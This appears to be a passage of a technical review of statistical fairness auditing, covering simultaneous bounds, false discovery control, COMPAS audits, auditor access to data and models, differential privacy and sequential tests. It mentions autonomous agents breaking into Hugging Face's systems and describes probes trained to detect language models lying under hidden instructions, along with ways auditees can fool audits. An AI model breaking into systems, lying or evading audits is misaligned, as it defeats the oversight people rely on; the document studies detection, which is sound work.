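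To handle small groups, Kearns and colleagues instead multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and require the product to stay under a limit. With a limit of 0.01, a group with half the population may have a gap of at most 2 points, while a group with 2% of it may have a gap of 50 points. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the minorities an audit is meant to protect, and that a group whose share is smaller than the limit gets no protection. The rule also discourages data collection. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a small group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the product is 0.007 and the model passes. If the company collects more records and the group's share rises to 20%, the product becomes 0.14 and the same model fails.

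This objection does not apply to the bounds of Cherian and Candès, because they use the same tolerance for every group. Very small groups will seldom be certified or flagged. An audit report should list them as undetermined, because readers may otherwise take the absence of a flag as a favorable result.

### How well the certificates work

Cherian and Candès illustrate the bounds with a model that predicts a range instead of a single value. It uses conformal prediction, which guarantees that the range contains the true value for 90% of cases on average, but this share, called the coverage, may be lower for some kinds of case. Their artificial data have one input, a number from 0 to 5. They marked 51 points on this scale, one every 0.1, and audited the interval between every pair of points, which gave 1,275 overlapping groups. The loss was 1 if the range contained the true value, and the target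 was 0.9. They could state with 95% confidence that the coverage was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. The 95% confidence applies to all 1,275 bounds together, so an auditor can look through them and report the worst.

The guarantee is exact only as the sample grows without limit, and small audits make more errors than their stated confidence level implies. In simulations that aimed for 90% confidence, all the bounds held at once in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 held-out cases, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

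An auditor who has fixed a tolerance can instead decide whether to certify each group, while limiting the chance of issuing even one false certificate. To certify that a disparity is within the tolerance in both directions, the auditor runs an equivalence test on each group. Certificates are hard to obtain even when the standard is met. In one simulation with 1,600 cases, the method certified 71% of the intervals that met the standard. In the conformal prediction example, it certified only 6%, because most of the intervals that met the 90% standard did so narrowly.

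### Flagging and the false discovery rate

A false flag usually does less harm than a false certificate, since someone can investigate a flagged group further. Cherian and Candès therefore use a weaker protection for flags, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. With a 10% limit, an audit that flags 20 groups should contain at most about two wrong flags, on average over many audits, though the auditor cannot tell which flags are wrong.

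The calculation starts with a p-value for each group, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were exactly at the tolerance. The auditor subtracts the tolerance from the observed disparity, divides by a standard error from the bootstrap, and looks up the result in the normal distribution. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which is its rank divided by the number of groups, times the chosen rate. Here is an invented audit of six groups at a rate of 10%:

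| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank ÷ 6 × 0.10) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.017 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.033 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.050 | No |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.067 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.083 | No |
| 6 | 0.700 | 0.100 | No |

The auditor finds the last row within its limit, here rank 4, and flags that group and every group above it. This includes the group at rank 3, even though it exceeds its own limit. Six separate tests at the 10% level would have flagged five groups, and a Bonferroni correction would have flagged only one.

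Cherian and Candès prove that, in large samples, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate within the chosen limit if the target is known in advance and either the groups do not overlap or the loss is always 0 or 1. Error rates meet the second condition, so the groups can overlap when an audit measures them. The proof does not cover the usual case, in which the target is an average from the same sample, but they expect the result to hold there too. They tested the procedure on California census data with models that predicted income and 89 groups defined by age, race and sex. Over 1,000 trials at each sample size from 100 to 3,200, the actual false discovery rate never exceeded 4.5%, against a permitted 10%.

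### COMPAS by race, sex and age

Cherian and Candès applied both methods to ProPublica's COMPAS data. They used 6,781 defendants and formed groups by combining race, sex and age. They give the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. They flagged any group whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average for all defendants, with a false discovery rate of 10%.

Among black defendants, the audit found the disparity in the younger ones. It also flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their race or sex. This pattern, which ProPublica's comparison by race alone could not show, suggests that age accounts for part of how COMPAS scores young black defendants. The flags do not separate the effect of age from that of race, so they don't rule out a racial disparity in the score.

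Cherian and Candès then audited the positive predictive value, Northpointe's preferred measure. Among defendants marked as higher risk, they certified with 90% confidence that the share with a new arrest was at least 1.87 points higher for black defendants than for white ones. This supports the company's claim that the label was no less reliable for black defendants. But the audit also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, whose predictive values were each more than 5 points below average. These flags hardly count as separate findings, because each group contains the next. The excess of reoffenders in ProPublica's data also affects all the results on predictive values.

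### Populations that differ from the sample

A lender may want to know how its model would perform in a town whose applicants are older than those in the hold-out sample. Testing a group gives its members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0, and Cherian and Candès extend their bounds to other weights. If applicants over 60 get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, the weighted average loss estimates the model's performance in an older population.

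The bounds can cover infinitely many smooth weightings at once, so the auditor does not need to know beforehand which population will matter. Finding the largest difference then reduces to a standard matrix calculation, and an audit takes about 1.5 seconds on a laptop. In one example with 1,000 held-out cases, Cherian and Candès weighted the data towards three separate stretches of the input scale and obtained a lower bound of 84.0% on the coverage there.

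Reweighting has two limits that no calculation can remove. It assumes that a 65-year-old in the new town behaves like a 65-year-old in the sample with the same recorded details, and it provides no information about kinds of people missing from the sample.

### Empirical likelihood as an alternative to resampling

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bootstrap with a method that needs no resampling. Each record in the hold-out sample starts with an equal weight. The auditor proposes a value for the disparity and calculates how much the weights must change for the weighted sample to match it. If a small change is enough, the proposed value is compatible with the data.

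Take a group of 100 people without the predicted outcome, 30 of whom the model wrongly marked. To test whether the true false positive rate could be 25%, the auditor reduces the total weight of those 30 people from 30% to 25% and increases the weight of the other 70 to match. The test statistic is

$$-2\left[30\ln\frac{0.25}{0.30}+70\ln\frac{0.75}{0.70}\right]\approx 1.3$$

In large samples this statistic follows the chi-squared distribution, which puts the 95% limit for one group at 3.84. A rate of 25% falls within that limit and stays in the confidence interval, but a rate of 20% gives 5.6 and is excluded. For several groups, the auditor adjusts the weights to match all the proposed disparities at once, and the limit rises with the number of groups. A faster variant measures how far the weights move by squared distance, so a direct formula gives the answer.

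Tang and colleagues compared both versions with the bootstrap in several simulated set-ups, each with 2,000 to 8,000 cases and two to ten non-overlapping groups. They ran 2,000 simulated audits of each set-up. The confidence regions were meant to contain the true disparities 95% of the time. Empirical likelihood achieved 93.7% to 95.5%, the fast variant 91.0% to 95.2%, and the bootstrap 89.4% to 93.3%.

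This comparison is less favourable to the new method than it looks. Tang and colleagues used the bootstrap without the rescaling that Cherian and Candès recommend. The bootstrap's shortfall in coverage also did not shrink as the samples grew, which is odd because its coverage should converge on the stated level. The version Tang and colleagues cite produces one-sided bounds, and applying its 95% value on both sides would give coverage of about 90%. That may explain much of the gap, but the paper gives too little detail to be sure.

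The methods differ in speed, but this matters little for a single audit. With ten groups and 4,000 cases, the bootstrap took 50 minutes, empirical likelihood 28 minutes and its fast variant about 2 seconds. These times appear to cover all 2,000 repetitions, so one bootstrap audit would take about 1.5 seconds. With 400 cases and still ten groups, ordinary empirical likelihood was slower than the bootstrap.

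Tang and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that COMPAS's predictive value is 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and concluded that the two values differ. Their interval is about as narrow as it would be if the value for white defendants were known exactly. But that value is the less certain of the two, because ProPublica's counts include only 854 white defendants marked as higher risk, against 2,174 black defendants. The usual formula for the difference between two rates accounts for the uncertainty in both and gives an interval from just below zero to 7.7 points, so these counts do not quite establish a difference at the 95% level.

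The two papers' flags on COMPAS partly agree:

| Audit | Measure and reference | Tolerance | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherian and Candès | False positive rate, against all defendants | 5 points higher | Younger black defendants and nearly all groups under 25 |
| Cherian and Candès | Predictive value, against all defendants | 5 points lower | Women, women under 25, white women under 25 |
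| Tang and colleagues | Predictive value, against white defendants | 1 point higher | Black men under 25 |
| Tang and colleagues | Predictive value, against all defendants | 1 point lower | Women under 25, white defendants over 45 |

The later paper's abstract reports a higher "positive prediction rate" for young black men, which would normally mean that COMPAS marked them as higher risk more often. The analysis actually measured how often that mark proved correct. Young black defendants thus belong to groups with both a high false positive rate and a high predictive value, a combination that is likely when arrest rates differ between groups.

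### Certificates that are easier to earn with less data

Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair when the confidence region for its disparities includes zero for every group. Under this rule, the earlier model with an 8-point gap fails with the sample of 1,200 people but passes with the sample of 300, although the error rates are identical. The rule is too strict when samples are very large. With 100,000 people in each group and error rates near 25%, a model can fail because of a half-point gap.

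Testing several groups jointly gives a model another way to pass. For ten groups that do not overlap, the 95% limit on the test statistic is 18.3. A group whose disparity is three standard errors from zero adds about 9 to the statistic, and nine groups with no disparity add about 1 each. The total of 18 is just under the limit, so the model would typically receive a certificate covering all ten groups, even though the group with the disparity would have failed by a wide margin if tested alone. An auditee who could influence the list of groups would therefore have a reason to add more.

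In Himmelreich and colleagues' terms, an optimistic auditor presumes that a model is fair, and a pessimistic one presumes that it is unfair. They apply both presumptions to a minimum standard for every group instead of to equality between groups. Suppose a model must be right for 70% of each group, and a group has 20 members. Under their formulas, the optimist accepts a model that is right for 11 of the 20, while the pessimist rejects one that is right for 16. Neither verdict describes well what 20 cases can show. Cherian and Candès take the pessimist's approach, which a certificate of fairness requires, and Tang and colleagues take the optimist's. Their confidence regions are still useful if an auditor compares them with a tolerance instead of with zero.

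### Independent cases and chosen groups

Both methods assume that the cases are independent draws from one population. But loans in a town whose main employer has just closed may default together, and a defendant scored twice supplies two related records. When cases are related, the true uncertainty is usually larger than the calculated one. An auditor can reduce the problem by resampling whole towns or people instead of single records, but the proofs above do not cover this kind of resampling.

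Someone must also choose which groups to test. COMPAS auditors could combine race, sex and age because the records included them. They could not have examined defendants with disabilities if nobody had recorded disability. A simultaneous guarantee covers every group on the auditor's list, including one that attracts attention only after the results are in, but no group outside the list.

An auditor who does not know which groups to test can use the data to find them, provided that the tests use different data. Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the hold-out sample in two. The auditor searches one part for groups with unusually high error rates, for instance with a program that repeatedly divides people by age, sex or other characteristics. The auditor then tests only those groups on the other part. With an even split, each test has half the data, so its margin of error is about 40% wider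 than with the full sample.

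## How much data and model access an audit needs

In practice, the auditee usually decides what an outside auditor gets to see, whatever the audit requires. The auditor may receive anything from a page of totals to the model itself:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Summary tables | Compare rates between the groups in the tables |
| Individual records with predictions | Compute any rate for any recorded group |
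| Individual records without predictions | Build a copy of the model and test the copy |
| Free querying | Submit any input, including invented people, and observe the output |
| Model internals | Inspect or modify the weights and internal computations |
| Documents about development | Examine the code, training data, design decisions and the company's own tests |

*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) divides access into seven levels and suggests giving auditors more access as the risk rises. But auditors do not always get these levels in order. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an August 2026 investigation that took place after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model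 involved.

Writers also use "black-box access" in two senses. Zaccour and colleagues include audits in which the auditor only sees a fixed sample of inputs and outputs. In the debate over model access, the phrase usually means that the auditor can query the model freely with inputs of their choice. A hold-out sample gives less access than free querying, because the auditor cannot test what the model would have predicted for a slightly different applicant.

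### Three audits with limited data

Summary tables were enough to shift the burden of proof in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The tax authority had pursued suspected benefit fraud so harshly that a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the result an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned. Several dozen parents then complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) that the authority had also discriminated against them. The number of complaints led the institute to demand access to the authority's data, according to its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*.

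According to an account on the blog of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the institute requested records on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018. Data protection rules kept the records inside the authority's computer systems, so the investigators worked there. Each of their two requests took about five months. For each enforcement measure, they used the individual records to make a table of four numbers, showing how many parents of foreign descent and how many of Dutch descent had experienced the measure, and how many of each had not. Their statistical analysis needed only these tables. Zaccour and colleagues incorrectly cite the case as a comparison by gender in which the auditors had only tables.

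The investigators expressed each difference as an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. A group's odds are the number of people who experienced the measure divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio for the authority's risk classification was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018. For the label "intent or gross negligence", it was 6.99 and 5.08 in the same years. Dutch News' *Ethnic minority parents were treated more harshly by tax officials* (2022) reported that this label excluded parents from debt repayment schemes, and gave the 2014 ratios as "eight times" and "seven times" more likely. This reading is accurate only for rare outcomes. If half of the parents of foreign descent had been in the high-risk class, an odds ratio of 8.39 would make them about 4.7 times as likely as the other parents to be in it.

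European case law set no threshold for the institute to apply. The institute reasoned that if half the population were of foreign descent, an odds ratio of 3.52, the 2018 figure for one selection rule, would mean that 78 of every 100 selected parents were of foreign descent. It judged a shift of more than 25 percentage points from an even split to be significant. It also counted one measure that fell below this threshold, because the disadvantage persisted over several years. The institute concluded that there was a presumption of indirect discrimination, so the tax authority now had to disprove discrimination in each complaint.

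The tables did not record which parents were actually ineligible, so they could show unequal selection but not unequal error rates. They also could not show why selection was unequal. Other Dutch authorities had already found that one of the tax authority's algorithms used foreign nationality as a risk factor, which a table of totals would not have revealed.

An auditor who has individual records and predictions can choose which groups to compare and which measures to use. ProPublica had such records for COMPAS. Zaccour and colleagues cite another example, Koulish and Evans's 2021 audit of the risk classification tool of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Koulish and Evans obtained the records through court orders and could compare people by several kinds of social vulnerability.

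The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net audited the fraud detection algorithm of France's family allowance fund in 2023 without predictions, any way to query the model, or real records with known outcomes. An auditor normally needs such records to build a faithful replica of a model. The group knew what the fund had trained the model to optimise, so it built a replica and tested it on invented typical claimants.

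### What poor data do to the result

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models to measure how far poor data mislead an auditor. One model predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in the state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted which of 221,702 low-income people in New York State had public health insurance. The auditor's samples contained about 7,750 and 66,500 people, respectively. The researchers calculated the racial disparity in each full sample and used its 95% confidence interval as the benchmark.

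They then damaged the data in five ways and simulated auditors with summary tables, with records and predictions, and with records alone. The table gives one level of damage for each kind, averaged over both data sets and three measures of disparity:

| Kind of loss | Auditor's data | Estimates inside the benchmark interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of people removed | Records with predictions | 68% |
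| 6 of the model's 18 features removed | Records with predictions | 26% |
| 5% of values missing, in the disadvantaged group only | Records with predictions | 37% |
| Artificial people instead of real ones | Records with predictions | 4% to 9%, depending on the generator |
| Noise added for privacy (ε = 0.1, explained below) | Summary tables | 95% |

The fall to 68% is close to the 72% or so that sampling theory predicts for any audit that loses 70% of its cases, whatever its original size. A large full sample gives a narrow benchmark interval, so even a small error can put an estimate outside it. In the insurance data, the remaining 30% was still about 20,000 people, and an estimate just outside the interval would have been wrong by only a point or two.

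Small samples also caused a worse error, which was to get the direction of a disparity wrong. In the parole data, the model marked black people as future reoffenders more often than white people, by 7 percentage points. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and in 25% of samples of 500, the gap was reversed, so an auditor would have concluded that the model disadvantaged white people. Based on the usual standard error, this should happen in only about 1% of the larger samples and 5% of the smaller ones. Some of the excess may come from the study's design, because the researchers also retrained the model for each random split of the data and resampled within each small sample. When the true disparity was large, samples were very unlikely to get its direction wrong.

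Missing features matter only if the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records. The rates do not change if the auditee computes the predictions before deleting columns. Zaccour and colleagues ran models on incomplete records, removing the least important features first, and found the estimates unreliable after two or three removals in the insurance data and after five to seven in the parole data. They conclude that auditees can leave out unimportant features, and the auditor's verdict often stayed the same. But removing one feature left only 60% of estimates inside the benchmark interval. An outside auditor who does not know the full list of features cannot tell that one is missing.

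Missing values made the estimates similarly unreliable when they affected only one group. When 1% of the disadvantaged group's values for the five most important features were missing, 72% of estimates stayed within the interval. The estimates overstated the disparity when the model treated the groups alike and understated it when the true disparity was large.

The simulation may partly explain this tendency to understate large disparities. Both models had fairly small racial disparities, so the researchers created large ones by relabelling people. They assigned 95% of those with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group. Group membership then depended on the original predictions, so any damage that changed a prediction was likely to shrink the gap.

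### Synthetic data and replicas

A program makes synthetic data by learning the statistical patterns in real records and generating artificial records that follow them. The auditor receives individual records, but none describes a real person. Consultancies and auditing groups already present synthetic data as a way to protect privacy during an audit.

Zaccour and colleagues tested four synthetic data generators and found none suitable for audits. Whenever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. In the records from one generator, PrivBayes, treatment looked equal whether the true disparity was small or large. Generators add random noise and tend to lose unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities. An auditee could therefore appear cooperative by handing over thousands of detailed synthetic records that hide the disparity.

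An auditor with real records but no predictions can train a replica of the model. In the simulations, these audits were as reliable as audits using the real predictions when both tested the same number of people. But the auditor had to use 70% of the records to train the replica. In the parole study, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data to place 90% of estimates inside the benchmark interval. The simulated auditors also knew the type of model and its settings, and their data matched the original training data. Zaccour and colleagues expect replicas to be misleading when these conditions don't hold. Even a good replica shows only how a model built this way would behave, and the deployed model may differ.

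### Summary tables with differential privacy

A table of totals can still expose someone. If a company publishes one table before a person joins the data and another afterwards, the difference between them reveals that person's result. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to what the company publishes. Formally, a method *M* has this property if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

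for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person, and any set of possible results *S*. A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. At *ε* = 0.5, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.65.

The auditee can add noise to each count in a table, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*. In the earlier group of 400 people without the predicted outcome, the model wrongly marked 120, a false positive rate of 30%. At *ε* = 0.5, the noise typically changes each count by about three people and the rate by about half a point, which is small compared with the sampling error of 2.3 points. At *ε* = 0.05, the noise is ten times as large and changes the rate by about 5 points.

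Larger samples can tolerate more noise. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, 84% of the estimates from the full samples stayed inside the benchmark interval even at *ε* = 0.05. They consider this value usable with more than 5,000 people, whereas a sample of 1,000 requires an *ε* of about 0.5. At *ε* = 1, only 20% to 65% of the estimates from 1,000 people fell inside the interval. The small sample was mostly responsible, since the noise changed each count by only a person or two.

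They judge that an auditor with such a table would hardly ever misread it, even with 1,000 people. This is hard to reconcile with the wrong-sign results from samples of that size, because a noisy table cannot be more reliable than the records behind it. It is safer to conclude that reasonable noise adds little error to a large audit but does not make a small one reliable. Small groups, such as those defined by several attributes at once, remain a problem.

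Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organisations publish these tables by default and state the sample size and *ε*. But they do not want the tables to replace individual records, because an auditor cannot investigate a group or a cause that the tables leave out. In an audit of recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, auditors partly avoided this problem by submitting their own analyses and receiving noisy totals.

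### The dispute over model access

Even with perfect records, an auditor may still need to see inside the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone cannot support a thorough audit. Queries can uncover failures, but a system has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so queries cannot rule failures out without further assumptions. A model may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them.

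With access to the internals, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use this to search for failures directly. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but one with access to the internals can test whether the model's computations distinguish conservative from liberal users. If they do not, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot will not flatter users in this way.

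Development documents can help explain a problem and identify who was responsible. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook's ranking algorithm once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights early might have made the company justify them.

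Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires, at minimum, the ability to query the trained model. Documents, training data and code cannot replace this access because only the trained model provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. Developers can follow the same procedure with the same data and still produce models that differ in accuracy or fairness.

They also see advantages in querying that deeper access does not always offer. Querying reveals less about trade secrets and personal data. The same test works on different systems, remains usable when a developer redesigns the model, and takes few resources to repeat. Auditors can use it before release to test situations that have not yet occurred. They can also choose each new query based on earlier answers, which makes a violation easier to detect without causing more false alarms.

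An auditee can send an auditor's queries to a different model from the one it deploys, so the results are not guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, although Cen and Alur write that they are. Some cryptographic checks exist to prevent this substitution.

The two positions overlap. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries, and Casper and colleagues list test sets among the methods that need no internal access. The access an audit needs depends largely on whether it concerns average behaviour or the worst case. A random sample is enough to estimate an average, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than queries in New York City's audits of hiring software, which compare selection rates. But an average is little help in finding out whether any wording can defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

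A hold-out sample is suited to questions about averages:

| Question | Can a hold-out sample answer it? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model select groups at different rates? | Yes, if group membership is known | Nothing |
| Does it make more errors about one group? | Yes, if the outcomes are known too | Nothing |
| Would this applicant's result change with a different address? | Seldom | Free querying |
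| Does some rare input cause a serious failure? | Only if the sample happens to include it | Free querying, and preferably model internals |
| Why does the model treat groups differently? | No | Model internals and documents |
| What did the developer know or intend? | No | Documents |
| Are these the model's real predictions? | No | A way to verify them |

Rare failures are easy to miss. If a model fails badly in one case out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing such a case.

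Companies resist deeper access mainly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors can work without taking a copy of the model. A company could let auditors run their own programs on its servers, or work in a secure room on its premises, as the operators of nuclear facilities admit international inspectors. Confidentiality contracts already place similar limits on financial auditors. The Dutch investigators similarly analysed the tax authority's records without removing them.

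### Trading access for data and computing power

A company that refuses access to its model might still agree to provide more data. Goyal, Cen and colleagues tested whether more data can make up for less access. In place of a human auditor, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many of the model's answers it received, and how many adjustable parameters it had, which stood for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the numerical score behind that answer and the hidden layers, which hold the model's intermediate calculations. The researchers ran each combination 64 times and mapped the best result, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it typically was.

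The probe's first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small models with a wide range of gaps and gave the probe 4 to 100 answers at a time. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more answers reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was fairly large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers and can be calculated from the answers alone.

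This result supports hold-out audits, but the apparent need for computing power probably does not apply to them. Subtracting one average from another takes almost no computing power. Training a neural network to do the same job takes much more, and the researchers also trained this probe on 1,155 similar models whose true gaps they knew, a collection no real auditor has.

In the second task, the probe had to detect manipulated answers. It received a question and the developer's reported answer, which was sometimes the model's answer to a different question. The probe's score was the probability that it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. With only the final yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of answers it received. On average, the numerical score behind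 the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. More data helped only up to about 100 questions per model.

An auditor who receives a file of yes-or-no predictions is in the same position as the probe with the least access, and cannot tell from a single prediction whether the auditee ran the model on that person's record. But the experiment covers only cheating in which the simulated developer substituted another question and then reported the model's internal calculations truthfully. Goyal and colleagues expect those calculations to be harder to fake than a final answer, but they did not test a developer who tried to fake them.

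Both tasks used small models with five numerical inputs and artificial data. Real credit or hiring models may have hundreds of inputs, missing values and features correlated with race, so the effects may differ in size. The two broader findings are more dependable because they follow from the tasks themselves: a selection gap is a property of the model's answers, and a plausible false answer looks like a true one.

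In the third task, the probe had to detect lies in replies from four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input never included the instructions.

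With only the text of the reply, the probe's score ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data could not fully make up for missing access. On average, the probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. For Mistral, however, enough extra data could replace the hidden layers, and deeper layers continued to help. A rule on access that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

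With full access and the most data, the probe's average score fell from 0.99 on lies like those in its training to 0.67 on new kinds. In one test, where a model changed its usual answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the probe scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Access to the hidden layers made the probe worse on these lies. More training data also tended to lower its scores on new kinds of lie, although there were exceptions.

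Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. For Llama, the drop was smallest in a game where the instructions can also tell the model to lie, which fits this explanation. Even an auditor with full access would therefore need examples of the kind of lie under investigation before trusting such a detector.

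## Whether the result describes the system people actually meet

An auditor can calculate a disparity correctly and still not describe the system people actually use. The company may have tuned its model to the auditor's sample. The model or the population may have changed since the audit. Or the auditor may have received different answers from those that ordinary users get.

### Samples that wear out

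In the earlier example, the model's false positive rate was 8 percentage points higher in group A than in group B, with a standard error of 2.7 points. After failing the audit, the company could ask the auditor to test new versions on the same 1,200 people. If it submits 100 versions that all have a true gap of 8 points, and chance affects each one independently, the smallest measured gap will typically be about 1 point. The company can then deploy that version, although it is no fairer than the others. In practice, versions of one model share many predictions, so the smallest measured gap would typically be larger, but it would still tend to shrink as the company submitted more versions.

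The sample becomes unreliable sooner if the company uses each result to design the next version. Suppose the company changes the prediction for one person at a time. If the false positive rate changes, that person did not reoffend. About 1,000 such tests would reveal every outcome in a sample of 1,000. In general, according to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a sample can answer reliably may grow exponentially with its size if an analyst fixes them all in advance, but grows only in proportion to its size if each question depends on earlier answers.

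Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, offer a way to slow this down. Feldman (2015), in *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting*, sums it up in two rules: checking a result should reveal nothing about the hold-out data, and every answer should include a little random noise. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the hold-out sample. In an audit it would work like this:

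1. The company asks for a figure, such as the false positive rate of a new version in group A.
2. The algorithm calculates the figure twice, once on the company's own data and once on the hold-out sample.
3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, which itself includes some noise, the algorithm returns the figure from the company's own data. The company already had that figure, so it learns almost nothing about the sample.
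4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the hold-out figure with noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.

The auditor retires the sample when the budget runs out. The University of Pennsylvania's announcement, *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015), says the algorithm could warn users when they are about to exhaust a data set.

The noise provides differential privacy, as it does for summary tables. If no single record can change the answers much, a model tuned to those answers cannot depend much on the particular people in the sample. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), this guarantee holds however an analyst chooses the questions, so it should also cover a company that is trying to pass an audit. With this method, the number of questions can grow with the square of the sample size.

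But the guarantee applies only if the company sees nothing except the answers. In many audits, the auditor has to send people's records to the company to get predictions, and noise cannot protect records the company already has. Keeping the outcomes secret helps protect estimates of error rates but not of selection rates. An auditor who cannot run the model independently should therefore use each sample for only one audit and then draw a fresh one, for example from the operator's logs. The Broward County records are an extreme case because researchers have shared them since 2016, so any developer could have trained or tuned a newer model on them. A fresh sample also reflects the people the system judges now.

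### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A lender may retrain its model every month, and a recession can change who applies for loans. A single audit can't detect later changes, so an auditor might test the gap again with each new batch of decisions. But false alarms add up over repeated tests, just as they do across groups. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a fair model at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually flag almost every fair model as unfair.

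*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on credit, census and insurance data in which uncorrected repeated tests raised false alarms more than half the time in some set-ups. An auditor can prevent this by halving the significance level with each batch of data, but a 5% level then falls to about 0.005% by the tenth batch, which makes the test slow to detect a real violation.

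### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues instead imagine a gambler who thinks the model is unfair and bets on each new result. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the auditor receives one prediction from each group and updates the wealth:

$$K_t=K_{t-1}\left[1+\lambda_t\left(\hat Y_t^A-\hat Y_t^B\right)\right]$$

Here *K* is the wealth, and each *Ŷ* is 1 if the model marked the person as high risk and 0 otherwise. The stake *λ* sets how much of the wealth depends on the result. The gambler must choose it before seeing the round's predictions. To compare false positive rates, the auditor uses only people who did not reoffend. With a constant stake of 0.2, five rounds might go like this:

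| Round | Person from group A | Person from group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High risk | Low risk | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Low risk | Low risk | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Low risk | High risk | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | High risk | Low risk | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | High risk | Low risk | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the model treats the groups equally, gains and losses are equally likely and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every round and declare a violation as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the audit lasts.

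If the true rates are 30% and 22%, the best constant stake is about 0.2, and the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 360 pairs. A conventional test needed about 470 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. A real audit would take longer than 360 pairs because nobody knows the best stake beforehand. Chugg and colleagues start it at zero and let a standard learning rule adjust it after each round, within limits of −0.5 and 0.5.

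The time an audit needs depends mainly on the size of the gap, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the time. To test against a tolerance, the gambler splits the money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts the tolerance from the difference in every round. The auditor declares a violation when the money in either game reaches 40 times its starting amount. With an 8-point gap and a 5-point tolerance, only 3 points count towards the winnings, so the audit takes about seven times as long as it would with no tolerance.

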